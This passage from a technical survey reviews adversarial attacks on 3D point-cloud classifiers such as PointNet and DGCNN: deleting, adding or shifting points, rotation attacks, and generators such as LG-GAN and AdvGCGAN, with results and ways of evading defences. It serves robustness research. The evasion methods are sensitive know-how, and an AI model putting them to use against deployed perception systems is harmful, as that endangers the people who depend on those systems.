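$$s=-r^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial r},$$

where *L* is the training loss. A high score means that pulling the point inwards would make the network less sure of the correct class. Take two points that both have a gradient of −0.5, one at distance 0.8 and the other at 0.2. Their scores are 0.32 and 0.02, because the outer point has further to travel. (A straight-line estimate would multiply the gradient by *r* only once. The second factor comes from a rescaling of distance that Zheng and colleagues chose because it worked well.)

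The attack then runs in rounds:

1. Compute the gradient at every remaining point.
2. Find the centre, using the median of each coordinate, and score the points.
3. Delete the five points with the highest scores.
4. Repeat with the reduced cloud until the quota is used up, which takes 40 rounds for 200 points.

The repetition matters because deleting a critical point lets another point supply the maximum. These are the accuracies on ModelNet40:

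| Network | Up to 200 points deleted at random | 200 highest-scoring points deleted | Lowest-scoring points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87–89% | 44.3% | 91.4% |
| PointNet++ | 88–90% | 58.5% | 91.1% |
| DGCNN | 89–91% | 64.2% | 91.3% |

Zheng and colleagues also tried deleting the points that supplied the most pooled features. This left PointNet at 58.1%, which is less damage than deleting points by saliency score caused. A likely reason is that a count of features ignores whether they support the correct class. The improvement in the last column is not a usable repair, because computing the saliency scores requires the correct label.

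Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, looked for the fewest deletions that would change a network's classification. Their method finds the critical points and goes through them in some order. It deletes each point unless the deletion would raise the network's confidence in the correct class, and stops when the classification changes. It then tries putting each deleted point back, and leaves it in place if the classification is still wrong. If time remains, it starts again with another order. In one example, deleting 32 of 2,048 points made PointNet classify a man in a winter coat as a plant.

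They tested 200 objects per network on ModelNet40 and on objects cut out of LiDAR scans from KITTI, a collection of recordings made by a car in traffic. The second network, VoxNet, divides space into small cubes and combines neighbouring cubes:

| Network and data | Intact | 25% deleted at random | 25% chosen | 50% deleted at random | 50% chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | 82.5% | 79.4% | 17.9% | 78.2% | 4.1% |
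| PointNet, KITTI | 73.0% | 72.5% | 49.5% | 72.0% | 37.5% |
| VoxNet, ModelNet40 | 76.1% | 60.9% | 0% | 39.1% | 0% |
| VoxNet, KITTI | 71.5% | 55.5% | 0% | 30.0% | 0% |

On ModelNet40, VoxNet's accuracy fell to 0% after it lost 6.5% of its input. Using neighbourhoods therefore does not protect a network by itself, although it seems to have helped PointNet++ and DGCNN in the first table. PointNet did better on the real scans, perhaps because the KITTI task had only three classes (car, truck and other) and so fewer possible wrong answers.

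The method also works without access to the network's weights. An attacker can delete one point at a time and check whether the output scores change. This took about 24 seconds per KITTI object on PointNet, compared with five seconds when the weights were available. Wicker and Kwiatkowska prove that their search finds the smallest possible deletion if it tries every order. But a ModelNet cloud has about 450 to 500 critical points, too many to try in every order, and the ModelNet searches stopped after two or five seconds. The accuracies in the table are therefore upper limits, and a longer search could lower them.

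Deletion is now a routine test, and Naderi and Bajić list Drop100 and Drop200, which delete 100 and 200 points, as the popular versions. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) applies the same idea to whole road scenes. Some successful deletions may not count as adversarial examples, which are meant to fool a network but not a person. The deleted points tend to form clusters, such as the base of a lamp, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that people also mistake some of the remaining clouds for other objects.

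### Adding points

Max pooling makes a network unusually sensitive to added points. Suppose a feature has an average of 0.1 and a maximum of 0.4 over 1,024 points, and the attacker adds one point with a value of 0.9. Average pooling would raise the feature from 0.1 to about 0.101, while max pooling would raise it from 0.4 to 0.9, a value that no longer depends on the original 1,024 points. One added point can determine many features at once in this way. But added points can't lower any feature, so the attacker has to outweigh the evidence for the original chair instead of removing it.

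Xiang and colleagues, whose shifting attack on PointNet opened the previous section, also tried three ways of adding points to the same objects. One was to add individual points. They placed these exactly on the object's critical points, where they had no effect, then moved them using gradients and discarded any that had hardly moved. The search penalised either the Hausdorff or the Chamfer measure, and both versions succeeded in all 2,250 targeted attacks. The Hausdorff version added 88 points on average, while the Chamfer version added only 51 but left more obvious outliers.

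Clusters are harder to place than single points because all their points have to stay together. Xiang and colleagues therefore chose starting positions using eight objects from the class they wanted PointNet to output. They took the 32 most important critical points from each object, found where these points bunched together, and started a cluster of 32 points at each of the largest bunches. If the target class is "table", this in effect adds pieces of a table to a chair. The search then adjusted the points while keeping each cluster small and close to the object under attack. In the third attack, the added points formed miniature aeroplanes of 64 points each, to represent small drones hovering around an object.

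| Number added | Success with clusters | Average cluster width | Success with aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 0.54 | 54.6% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.31 | 93.8% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.18 | 97.3% |

A single cluster was unreliable and, at 0.54 wide, conspicuous, since it spanned more than a quarter of the width of the object's bounding sphere. Three clusters were more reliable and less conspicuous. The clusters also fooled a PointNet trained from different starting weights 48.3% of the time, compared with under 8% for single points. They fooled DGCNN 16.9% of the time and PointNet++ only 8.9%. These rates are for untargeted attacks, and attacks made directly against those networks can do much better. Xiang and colleagues left open how anyone would add the points in the real world.

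An attacker may want to limit how many points change, as well as how far they move. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) describes a search that penalises the number of points shifted or added. Changing about 4% of the points fooled networks such as PointNet around 90% of the time, on both CAD models and real scans. DGCNN needed the most changes. *Understanding Key Point Cloud Features for Development Three-dimensional Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the points this search picked were almost the same as PointNet's critical points, although the search was not designed to target them.

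### Rotating the object

An isometry is a transformation that leaves every distance between points unchanged. Rotations, reflections and translations are all isometries. Classifiers usually centre their input first, which cancels translations, so the ones that matter here are the matrices *A* that satisfy

$$A^{\mathsf T}A=I.$$

Rotating an object by 30 degrees about the z axis moves the point (1, 0, 0) to (0.866, 0.5, 0), a distance of 2 sin 15°, or about 0.52. The point (0, 1, 0) moves just as far, to (−0.5, 0.866, 0), but the two points are still √2 apart. The distance between every other pair of points also stays the same, so the object's shape does not change.

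This is a very large change in coordinates. If the 1,024 points of a cloud typically lie about 0.5 from the axis, the turn has an L2 distance of about 8.3, whereas Xiang and colleagues' shifting attack needed 0.30 on average. A limit of 0.05 on each coordinate, common in tests of shifting attacks, allows an object of radius 1 to turn by less than three degrees. A limit on changes of shape, such as a 1% limit on changes in the distance between any two points, allows every rotation. But it rules out lifting a point 0.05 off a surface, because the point's distance to a neighbour 0.05 away would grow by 41%. A network that withstands every attack allowed by one limit may therefore still fail under the other.

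*On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) builds two attacks on this idea. The first, Thompson Sampling Isometry (TSI), is a black-box search over rotations. Three angles, one for each axis, describe any rotation. TSI divides the range of each angle into four, which gives 64 boxes, and keeps a tally of successes and failures for each box. For every new attempt, it draws a plausible success rate for each box from its tally, picks the box with the highest draw and tries a random rotation from inside it. A box with few attempts has an uncertain success rate, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and is tried again. The tallies carry over from one object to the next, so the search gradually favours rotations that tend to work.

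The second attack, Combined Targeted Restricted Isometry (CTRI), is a white-box attack. It starts from the best rotation that TSI has found. If that rotation does not fool the network, CTRI adjusts the nine entries of the matrix by gradient to minimise

$$\sigma(A^{\mathsf T}A-I)+\lambda\,g_t(PA^{\mathsf T}).$$

The term *g_t* measures how far the target class is from being predicted, much like the score term in Xiang and colleagues' attack. The spectral norm σ is the largest relative change the matrix makes to any squared length. It is zero for a pure rotation and about 0.06 (1.03² − 1) when the object is stretched by 3% along one axis. CTRI can therefore deform the object slightly, but the penalty discourages large deformations.

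All the victim models had already trained on objects turned at random about the vertical axis. RS-CNN is another network that uses neighbourhoods. The success rates on ModelNet40 count only objects that the network had classified correctly:

| Network | TSI, one try | TSI, up to ten tries | CTRI, up to 7 steps | CTRI, up to 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 92.7% | 98.3% | 99.4% | 100% |
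| PointNet++ | 83.7% | 95.7% | 97.9% | 98.9% |
| DGCNN | 79.6% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| RS-CNN | 85.7% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

The first column shows that a single rotation fooled each network about 80% of the time or more, so an attacker hardly needs anything more elaborate. Even random rotations cause many errors. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) reports that PointNet classified 19.6% of randomly rotated objects correctly, and DGCNN 33.8%. Both had been trained with rotations about the vertical axis only, so they had never learned to recognize a chair on its side.

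This also changes the meaning of Zhao and colleagues' transfer results. Examples that CTRI made against one network fooled another 81% to 96% of the time, far more often than examples from earlier attacks did. But one try with TSI fooled the same networks 80% to 93% of the time. The gain from transfer over that baseline was at most ten percentage points, and in one case there was none.

### How small a turn is enough?

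A chair lying on its side is easy to recognise but also easy to notice. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks on PointNet with smaller rotations, allowing TSI up to 100 tries:

| Range of each starting angle | TSI success | CTRI success | Average CTRI penalty, where not zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±45° | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.20 |
| ±22.5° | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.21 |
| ±11.25° | 69.5% | 99.8% | 0.14 |
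| ±5.6° | 18.0% | 98.2% | 0.25 |
| ±2.8° | 5.5% | 95.5% | 0.36 |

Pure rotations in the last row's range succeeded only 5.5% of the time. CTRI raised this to over 95% by changing the matrix further, so the paper's abstract is misleading when it describes the row as a success rate of over 95% within an imperceptible range of rotation. A penalty of 0.36 corresponds to stretching the object by about 17% in some direction, or squeezing it by 20%. The largest penalty in that row, 2.6, corresponds to a stretch of 90%. The limit of 2.8 degrees applied only to the starting rotation, and CTRI could turn the object further because the penalty is zero for every rotation.

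There is strong evidence that rotation alone works as an attack even at about 11 degrees per axis, where TSI succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. A robot that picks up objects in unknown positions would encounter larger rotations than that even without an attacker.

### Training on rotated objects

The obvious defence is to train the network on rotated objects. Zhao and colleagues randomly rotated each training object with probability *p* and trained PointNet 15 times for each value of *p*. With *p* between 0.1 and 0.3, accuracy stayed around 90%, but TSI still succeeded about 80% of the time. With *p* at 1, TSI succeeded less often, but average accuracy fell to 69.5%. CTRI's success rate remained high at every value of *p*, as expected, since it can also stretch the object.

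Wang, Yang and Tao (2022), in *ART-Point*, trained on the most harmful rotations instead of random ones. They could not use CTRI to find them, because its examples may be deformed, so they wrote an attack that changes only the three angles. The effect of a small turn about the z axis follows from the gradients at the points:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\phi_z}=\sum_i\Big(x_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}-y_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\Big).$$

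At each step, the attack turns the object about whichever axis has the largest gradient. A rotation that fools the network on one bench often works on other benches. Wang, Yang and Tao therefore collected the harmful rotations for each class and drew on this pool during training, so that the network would not memorise one bad angle per object. They report that the resulting networks withstand random and adversarial rotations and lose little accuracy on upright objects. Unlike plain augmentation, their method concentrates training on the rotations where the network is weakest, but it does not guarantee robustness to rotations the search missed.

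### Networks that cannot see rotation

Another defence is to design the network so that its output does not depend on rotation. A rotation-invariant network replaces coordinates with quantities that stay the same when the object rotates, such as distances and angles between neighbouring points. An equivariant network keeps features that rotate with the object and discards the orientation only at the end. If the invariance is exact, every rotation gives the same output, so TSI cannot find one that changes the prediction.

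Both approaches lower accuracy on clean data, at least for PointNet. In the random-rotation test above, an equivariant version of PointNet reached 77.5%, almost four times the ordinary network's score but well below the 89.2% PointNet achieves on upright objects. The equivariant DGCNN reached 89.5%. *Adaptive Canonicalization* presents a method that instead brings each object into a suitable pose before classifying it, which raised DGCNN's accuracy to 91.8%.

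Approximate invariance to rotation does not protect a network well enough against an attacker who can try many rotations. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) compares a strictly equivariant PointNet with a relaxed version that can also use some information about direction. The relaxed version did as well or slightly better in ordinary tests, but the strict version was consistently more robust when the attacker could choose the worst of many random rotations.

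A more serious cost is sensitivity to noise. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, compared ten networks on five collections of objects. They measured how much a network's internal description of an object drifts when a disturbance goes from mild to severe, with zero meaning no drift. These are some results for ModelNet40:

| Network | Type | Drift under turns about the vertical axis | Drift under noise |
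|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | Ordinary | 0.259 | 0.143 |
| DGCNN | Ordinary | 0.169 | 0.105 |
| RIConv | Rotation-invariant | about 0 | 0.447 |
| RIConv++ | Rotation-invariant | about 0 | 0.537 |
| VN-DGCNN | Equivariant | about 0 | 0.154 |

The three rotation-invariant networks that Chowdhury and colleagues tested were among the most sensitive to noise on four of the five collections. Such networks measure angles from local reference axes, and small shifts in points can tilt those axes a lot. For example, raising a neighbour 0.05 away by 0.02 changes its direction by 22 degrees. Shifting attacks move points by similar amounts, so using these networks to defend against rotation may make those attacks easier. However, Chowdhury and colleagues used random noise and did not test any attacks.

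Different training removes part of this drawback. They retrained all ten networks to give similar descriptions of an object and its rotated, noisy and partly hidden copies, then tested them on ModelNet40-C, a separately designed benchmark with 15 kinds of random damage. Accuracy improved mainly on the kinds that resemble the disturbances used in retraining, such as rotation. RIConv++ and PointMLP, an ordinary network, tied for the best average accuracy at 82.3%. On rotated objects, RIConv++ scored 90.0% and the best ordinary network 88.5%, so suitable training now handles random rotations nearly as well as a special design. The case for exact invariance is stronger when an attacker picks the worst rotation, but CTRI could still stretch the object, which changes the distances and angles that an invariant network relies on.

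### Objects that survive being turned

Rotation is also a problem for attackers. Someone who prints an adversarial object cannot control how it will face the scanner, and a shape that fools the network from one angle may not fool it from another. Miao, Dong and colleagues set out to make objects that look natural and stay adversarial when turned (*Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, NeurIPS 2022).

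Their "isometric" means something different from Zhao and colleagues' use of the word. It concerns lengths measured along the surface. Rolling up a sheet of paper brings its ends closer together in space, but a line drawn on the paper keeps its length. Miao and colleagues try to preserve such lengths approximately by penalising changes in Gaussian curvature, which is zero for both the flat and the rolled sheet. On a surface made of triangles, the curvature at a corner *v* is

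$$K(v)=\frac{2\pi-\sum_i\theta_i}{A},$$

where the θ are the angles that meet there and *A* is the surrounding area. Six equilateral triangles that meet in a plane add up to 360 degrees, so the curvature is zero. Pull the corner out into a spike and the angles shrink, which raises the curvature and the penalty.

They present a theorem that similar curvature makes two surfaces nearly isometric, but it is weaker than it sounds. Stretching a flat square to twice its width doubles some lengths but leaves its curvature at zero. The theorem still holds in this case only because its definition of "nearly isometric" includes a constant that can be as large as necessary. The curvature penalty is good at preventing spikes and dents, but other terms in the objective have to keep the surface from stretching.

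Expectation over transformation (EOT), an older method for making the objects withstand rotation, averages the attack's loss over random transformations. Miao and colleagues' alternative, MaxOT, searches for the transformations under which the attack works worst. It uses a statistical model of earlier results to choose promising starting points, refines each one using gradients, and then adjusts the object to make the attack succeed under the whole set. Training a network on its worst rotations applies the same idea to defense.

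The attacks were targeted. Almost any rotation makes these networks give some wrong answer, so only the wrong answer the attacker chose shows that the altered shape is responsible. Under rotation, MaxOT raised the success rate from 76.2% to 82.5% on PointNet, from 74.3% to 84.1% on PointNet++ and from 65.7% to 72.4% on DGCNN. Miao and colleagues then printed and scanned 50 objects made with each method. Against PointNet, the success rate was 80.1% for MaxOT and 72.4% for EOT. With 50 objects per method, the gap is about four objects, so the printed test is better evidence that the attack still works after printing and scanning than that MaxOT beats EOT.

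## Adversarial shapes made by a generator: AdvPC, LG-GAN and AdvGCGAN

An iterative attack has to solve a new search problem for every object. Once it has found the shifts that turn one chair into a "table", it starts from nothing on the next chair. A generative attack does most of this work in advance, by training a network that outputs adversarial clouds. The attacker no longer looks for the best altered cloud *x′* but for the best weights θ of a network *G*:

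$$\min_{x'}\ f(x')+\lambda D(x,x')\quad\longrightarrow\quad \min_{\theta}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\Big[f\big(G_\theta(x)\big)+\lambda D\big(x,G_\theta(x)\big)\Big].$$

As before, *f* measures how far the victim model is from giving the answer the attacker wants, and *D* measures the size of the change. The mean is over a training set of shapes. After training, attacking a new object takes one run of *G*.

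Generators are attractive partly because they are fast. A network trained on many shapes may also learn changes that resemble the variation among real objects, whereas a search on one object tends to pull a few points off the surface. The learned changes should be harder to filter out and should fool more networks. AdvPC uses a trained network but still optimises each input separately. LG-GAN alters any shape in a single pass, and AdvGCGAN needs no original shape.

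### An autoencoder inside the attack

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from the code. If it has trained only on ordinary shapes, the rebuilt cloud tends to look ordinary even when someone has tampered with the input. Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues (2019), in *AdvPC*, put an autoencoder inside an attack. The perturbation Δ has to fool the victim both as it stands and after the autoencoder *G* has rebuilt the cloud:

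$$\min_{\Delta}\ (1-\gamma)\,f(x+\Delta)+\gamma\,f\big(G(x+\Delta)\big),\qquad |\Delta|\le\varepsilon\ \text{in every coordinate}.$$

Hamdi and colleagues set γ to 0.25, which gives the rebuilt cloud a quarter of the weight. The attack is still iterative, taking 200 projected gradient steps per object while the autoencoder's weights stay fixed. They also tried training a network to produce the perturbations, but found its success rate unsatisfactory.

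In one example, an ordinary attack alters a toilet, and the autoencoder restores a shape that PointNet recognises as a toilet. When AdvPC alters the toilet using the extra term, the rebuilt shape looks like a chair. The perturbation evidently contains some features of a chair, and other classifiers may respond to them too.

To measure transfer, they used the 250 objects from Xiang and colleagues' experiments and let each coordinate move by up to 0.18. These are some of the results:

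| Made against | Tested on | Error on unaltered objects | Xiang and colleagues, L2 | Tsai and colleagues | AdvPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | PointNet++ | 8.5% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 27.6% |
| PointNet | DGCNN | 6.3% | 6.8% | 6.0% | 22.4% |
| PointNet++ | PointNet | 7.2% | 7.6% | 6.4% | 12.0% |
| DGCNN | PointNet | 7.2% | 9.2% | 7.2% | 19.6% |
| DGCNN | PointNet++ | 8.5% | 31.2% | 14.0% | 64.4% |

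The success rates count every misclassified object, including those the network would have got wrong anyway. Discounting those errors, the two older attacks hardly transferred, except from DGCNN to PointNet++. AdvPC did transfer, but its gain over the ordinary error rate ranged from 5 to 56 percentage points. The limit of 0.18 is also generous, more than three times the usual 0.05.

Dai and Xiao (2024), in *Transferable 3D Adversarial Shape Completion using Diffusion Models*, later found much less transfer when they ran AdvPC against PointNet with a limit of 0.16 and tried the results on seven other networks. The average success rate was 12.0% on large classes from ModelNet40, but only 0.5% on aeroplanes, cars and chairs from ShapeNet. They point out that classes with few training examples are easier to attack. In their experiments with an ordinary gradient attack, the five largest ShapeNet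 classes made up half the data but only 14% of the successful transfers. AdvPC's transfer rates may therefore reflect poorly learned classes as well as the attack.

Hamdi and colleagues also tested AdvPC against five defences, using examples made against DGCNN. Without a defence, 94.8% of the examples succeeded. Deleting a random 10% of the points reduced this only to 80.0%. Outlier removal, which deletes points unusually far from their neighbours, reduced it to 36.8%, and training DGCNN on Xiang and colleagues' attacks reduced it to 39.6%. The strongest defence, at 17.2%, was a newly trained autoencoder, the same type of component that AdvPC was built around.

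### LG-GAN: any shape, any label, one pass

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which produces samples, against a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real data. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020) used a GAN in *LG-GAN*, which they describe as the first generation-based attack on point-cloud classifiers. "LG" stands for "label guided", because the generator takes both a clean cloud and the wrong label that the attacker wants the classifier to assign.

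An encoder built from PointNet++ layers extracts features from the cloud at four levels of detail, from all 2,048 points down to 256. A decoder then combines the features with the target label and outputs a new position for every point. The label enters at several layers of the decoder, which worked better than adding it once. The generator trains on three losses:

$$L=L_{\text{cls}}+\alpha L_{\text{rec}}+\beta L_{\text{dis}}.$$

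*L*<sub>cls</sub> is small when the victim outputs the target label, *L*<sub>rec</sub> is the L2 distance from the original cloud, and *L*<sub>dis</sub> is small when the discriminator classifies the result as a real shape. Zhou and colleagues set β to 1 and α to 0.001, so the loss gave little weight to staying close to the original.

Training took about eight hours on one graphics card. After that, an adversarial cloud took 0.04 seconds, while the search devised by Xiang and colleagues took about 41 seconds. The generator therefore saves time only if the attacker wants more than about 700 clouds. These are the targeted success rates against PointNet on ModelNet40:

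| Attack | No defence | 60–90% of points deleted at random | DUP-Net | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, L2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.006 |
| Iterative gradient | 73.0% | 14.5% | 3.3% | 0.132 |
| LG-GAN without discriminator | 97.1% | 85.0% | 72.0% | 0.028 |
| LG-GAN | 98.3% | 88.8% | 84.8% | 0.038 |

DUP-Net is a defence that removes outliers and then uses a network to add points. LG-GAN's resistance to it depends on how the points move as well as on the size of the change, since the iterative gradient attack changed the clouds more and almost always failed against the defence. The gradient attack scatters points around the surface, where a filter can find them, but LG-GAN bends the surface itself.

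The bending is visible, and Zhou and colleagues admit that the discriminator, which improved resistance to defences, also made the shapes harder to recognise. When they gave closeness to the original ten times more weight, the Chamfer distance fell to about 0.007, nearly as low as for the L2 search, but the success rate fell to around 90%.

Some of LG-GAN's success came from its output being slightly off-centre. Moving each cloud back to the origin cut the success rate to 82.6%, which is the fairer figure because many pipelines centre their input by default. The same correction cut the L2 attack's success rate from 100% to 0%, probably because that attack's search stops at a tie between two classes.

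LG-GAN's attacks also transfer poorly to networks other than the one it was trained against. Clouds made against PointNet produced the intended wrong label only 11.6% of the time on PointNet++ and 14.5% on DGCNN. A generator trained directly against PointNet++ succeeded 50.4% of the time, while the slower L2 search succeeded every time.

### From noise to a chair

AdvPC and LG-GAN start from a real object whose correct label is known. *Generating Unrestricted 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGCGAN, a generator that doesn't start from a real object. It takes a vector of random numbers and a label such as "chair" and produces a new chair that the victim network should misclassify.

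This required a different definition of an adversarial example. Let *o(x)* be the true label of a cloud *x*, the one a person would give it, and *C(x)* the label that the classifier gives it. An ordinary, "restricted" adversarial example is a small alteration of some real cloud that the classifier gets right. Dai and colleagues define the unrestricted kind by a single condition:

$$A_u=\{x : o(x)\neq C(x)\}.$$

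They adapted the idea from Song and colleagues, who generated adversarial photographs from scratch in 2018. Li and colleagues describe a related scheme for images, in which an attack may be imperceptible, visibly change the image while preserving its content, or use any input at all.

The definition sets no distance limit and doesn't require an attacker, so any object a classifier gets wrong is an unrestricted adversarial example, including the roughly 11% of the ModelNet40 test set that PointNet misclassifies. AdvGCGAN is meant to produce such examples on demand. But its output counts only if *o(x)* is "chair", and there is no original object whose label could confirm this.

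The generator builds a point cloud as a tree, with the noise and the label forming the root. At each level, it splits the existing nodes into more nodes, and a graph convolution updates each node by combining its features with those of related nodes. If every node split in two, 11 levels would turn one root into 2,048 points. The discriminator classifies each cloud as real or generated, and its auxiliary classifier predicts what the object is, which is how the generator learns what shape to produce for a label such as "chair".

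Training minimises a sum of four terms:

$$L=L_{\text{dis}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{obj}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{out}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{UL}}.$$

The discriminative loss *L*<sub>dis</sub> rewards clouds that pass as real and that the auxiliary classifier assigns to the requested class. The objective loss *L*<sub>obj</sub> drives the attack by pushing the victim towards a chosen wrong label or, in an untargeted attack, towards its second-ranked label. This loss applies only to clouds that the victim still classifies correctly, because pushing for a high-confidence misclassification would spoil the shapes.

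The outlier loss *L*<sub>out</sub> keeps points together:

$$L_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\ \max_{q\in N(p)}\lVert q-p\rVert,$$

where *N(p)* is the set of *p*'s neighbours. It works much like the neighbour penalty of Tsai and colleagues, but it uses the distance to each point's farthest neighbour and has no threshold. The uniform loss *L*<sub>UL</sub> discourages uneven density by comparing how many points fall in each small region and how far apart they are.

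Dai and colleagues train the generator in two stages. In the first, they leave out *L*<sub>obj</sub>, so the generator learns only to make realistic shapes. In the second, they add the attack, with a weight λ<sub>1</sub> of around 0.01. They argue that adversarial shapes must exist because the victim and the auxiliary classifier are different networks, so their boundaries between classes cannot coincide everywhere. The generator searches for shapes that the auxiliary classifier labels "chair" and the victim labels something else.

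### The chair results

Dai and colleagues trained on a version of ShapeNet with 16 classes and concentrated on aeroplanes, cars and chairs. Their main table gives these success rates for chairs:

| Attack | Victim | No defence | 20% of points deleted at random | Outlier removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient | PointNet | 66.14% | 3.12% | 2.53% |
| Carlini–Wagner (Xiang and colleagues) | PointNet | 100% | 0.41% | 0.31% |
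| LG-GAN | PointNet | 77.57% | 74.35% | 76.54% |
| AdvGCGAN | PointNet | 94.34% | 82.83% | 81.07% |
| AdvGCGAN | DGCNN | 98.58% | 96.95% | 99.97% |
| AdvGCGAN | PointNet++ | 99.97% | 95.96% | 35.39% |

(The AdvGCGAN rows are for the version without the uniform loss. Adding it changed most figures by only a few percentage points.)

The two filters stopped the Carlini–Wagner attack almost completely but barely affected LG-GAN. AdvGCGAN had the highest success rates against PointNet under both filters, although they weakened it more than LG-GAN. Outlier removal lowered AdvGCGAN's success rate by 13 percentage points and LG-GAN's by one.

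These filters were the only defences in the main comparison. Both are simple, and a generator trained to avoid stray points should pass them easily. The comparison did not include DUP-Net, adversarial training or an autoencoder, all of which Hamdi and colleagues had used. Dai and colleagues also present the figures for the other attacks "for reference only", since altering a given chair and generating a new one are different tasks.

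### When transfer is ambiguous

The transfer rates look even more impressive, with one striking exception:

| Attack and the network it was made against | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, PointNet | – | 2.15% | 1.25% |
| LG-GAN, PointNet | – | 31.75% | 27.62% |
| AdvGCGAN, PointNet | – | 99.98% | 60.49% |
| AdvGCGAN with uniform loss, PointNet | – | 99.75% | 74.74% |
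| AdvGCGAN, DGCNN | 2.13% | 97.70% | – |
| AdvGCGAN with uniform loss, DGCNN | 3.68% | 96.45% | – |

Shapes made against PointNet fooled DGCNN most of the time, but shapes made against DGCNN almost never fooled PointNet. Dai and colleagues explain that all three networks use the global shape, so an attack on it carries over to each of them, but an attack on DGCNN can exploit local detail that PointNet ignores.

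The PointNet++ column is a poor measure of the attack, because the generator already fooled PointNet++ about 99.9% of the time after the first stage of training, when it was only trying to make realistic objects and the attack term had not yet entered the loss. Dai and colleagues suggest that PointNet++ relies heavily on local detail, which is where the generated clouds differ from the real data. The result under outlier removal supports the reading that PointNet++ failed because the data was unfamiliar. Deleting a few stray points was enough for it to classify nearly two-thirds of the chairs correctly, so much of the problem lay in how the points were scattered rather than in the shape of the chair.

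The same baseline would be useful for the other two networks. If the generator already fooled DGCNN 50% of the time after the first stage, most of the 60.49% transfer from PointNet could be explained without any adversarial effect.

High transfer also means something different when there is no original. If an attack slightly alters a real chair and three networks then classify it as a table, all three are wrong, but if a generator makes a shape from scratch and three networks don't classify it as a chair, they may all be right. By this reasoning, AdvGCGAN's apparent failure to transfer from DGCNN to PointNet is the best evidence in the table that it works. PointNet classified about 98% of those shapes as the generator intended, which suggests that their overall form was right, but DGCNN misclassified nearly all of them.

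### Are they still chairs?

Dai and colleagues rely on the auxiliary classifier for the true label. Its output is weak evidence because the classifier is part of the system that makes the shapes. In the usual version of this design, it also trains on generated shapes with their intended labels, so it can learn to classify whatever the generator produces for "chair" as a chair. When it disagrees with the victim model, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which of them is wrong.

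They also compared the generated chairs with real ones statistically. One measure, coverage, is the share of real chairs that are the closest match for at least one generated chair. By Chamfer distance, coverage was 15% after the first stage and 3% after training against PointNet. By earth mover's distance, the effort needed to move one cloud's points onto another's, it went from 7% to 6%. For DGCNN the figures were 15% and 2%. Another measure, of how differently the generated and real chairs fill space, rose from 0.17 to 0.41 for PointNet and to 0.29 for DGCNN. Most of these numbers got clearly worse, and coverage was low to begin with, although Dai and colleagues conclude that the second stage does not notably reduce quality.

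Low coverage means that the generator keeps making a few kinds of chair, so a 94% success rate over thousands of outputs may come from a small number of distinct designs. That would be enough for an attacker with one object to disguise, but it is a narrow test of how well PointNet recognises chairs in general.

A labelling study with people would answer most of these questions. Suppose that PointNet misclassifies 943 of 1,000 generated chairs. If people recognise 900 of those 943 as chairs, the real success rate is 90%. If they recognise only 400, it is 40%, and some of PointNet's "errors" may match the labels that people give. The participants would also need to label real chairs as a baseline, and chairs from the first stage to separate the effect of the attack from the generator's ordinary flaws. Song and colleagues had people check their generated photographs, whereas Dai and colleagues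 offer pictures instead and concede that some of their shapes are still deformed.

### Diffusion models

More recent generative attacks use diffusion models. During training, a network learns to undo noise added to real shapes in many small steps. The model then generates a shape by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The attacker can interfere at every step of generation, so the model itself needs no adversarial training.

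Dai and Xiao, who had both worked on AdvGCGAN, built an attack called 3DAdvDiff on a published diffusion model that completes partial shapes. It works as follows:

1. Keep 200 points of a real object fixed and let the model fill in the rest of the 2,048 from noise.
2. Run the first 800 of 1,000 steps normally, because the cloud has no clear shape yet.
3. In each of the last 200 steps, nudge the 200 most influential points so that one or more substitute networks, which the attacker controls, become less sure of the correct class. The stronger version averages the gradient over five copies of the cloud, each with about half the generated points missing, so that the attack does not depend on particular points.
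4. Repeat the process from 20 viewpoints and keep only the clouds that fool the substitutes.

The fixed points tie the result to a real object, which AdvGCGAN lacked. But 200 points are less than a tenth of the cloud, so the model still decides most of the shape. These are the success rates on ShapeNet aeroplanes, cars and chairs:

| Attack | Unseen networks, average | Random deletion | Outlier removal | DUP-Net | IF-Defense | Hybrid training |
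|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPC | 0.5% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| 3DAdvDiff, one substitute | 36.6% | 82.2% | 9.9% | 9.6% | 30.0% | 9.4% |
| 3DAdvDiff, three substitutes | 90.1% | 85.9% | 49.1% | 36.9% | 22.5% | 96.1% |

(The defended network is PointNet. IF-Defense removes outliers and then repairs the surface, and hybrid training mixes adversarial examples into the training data.)

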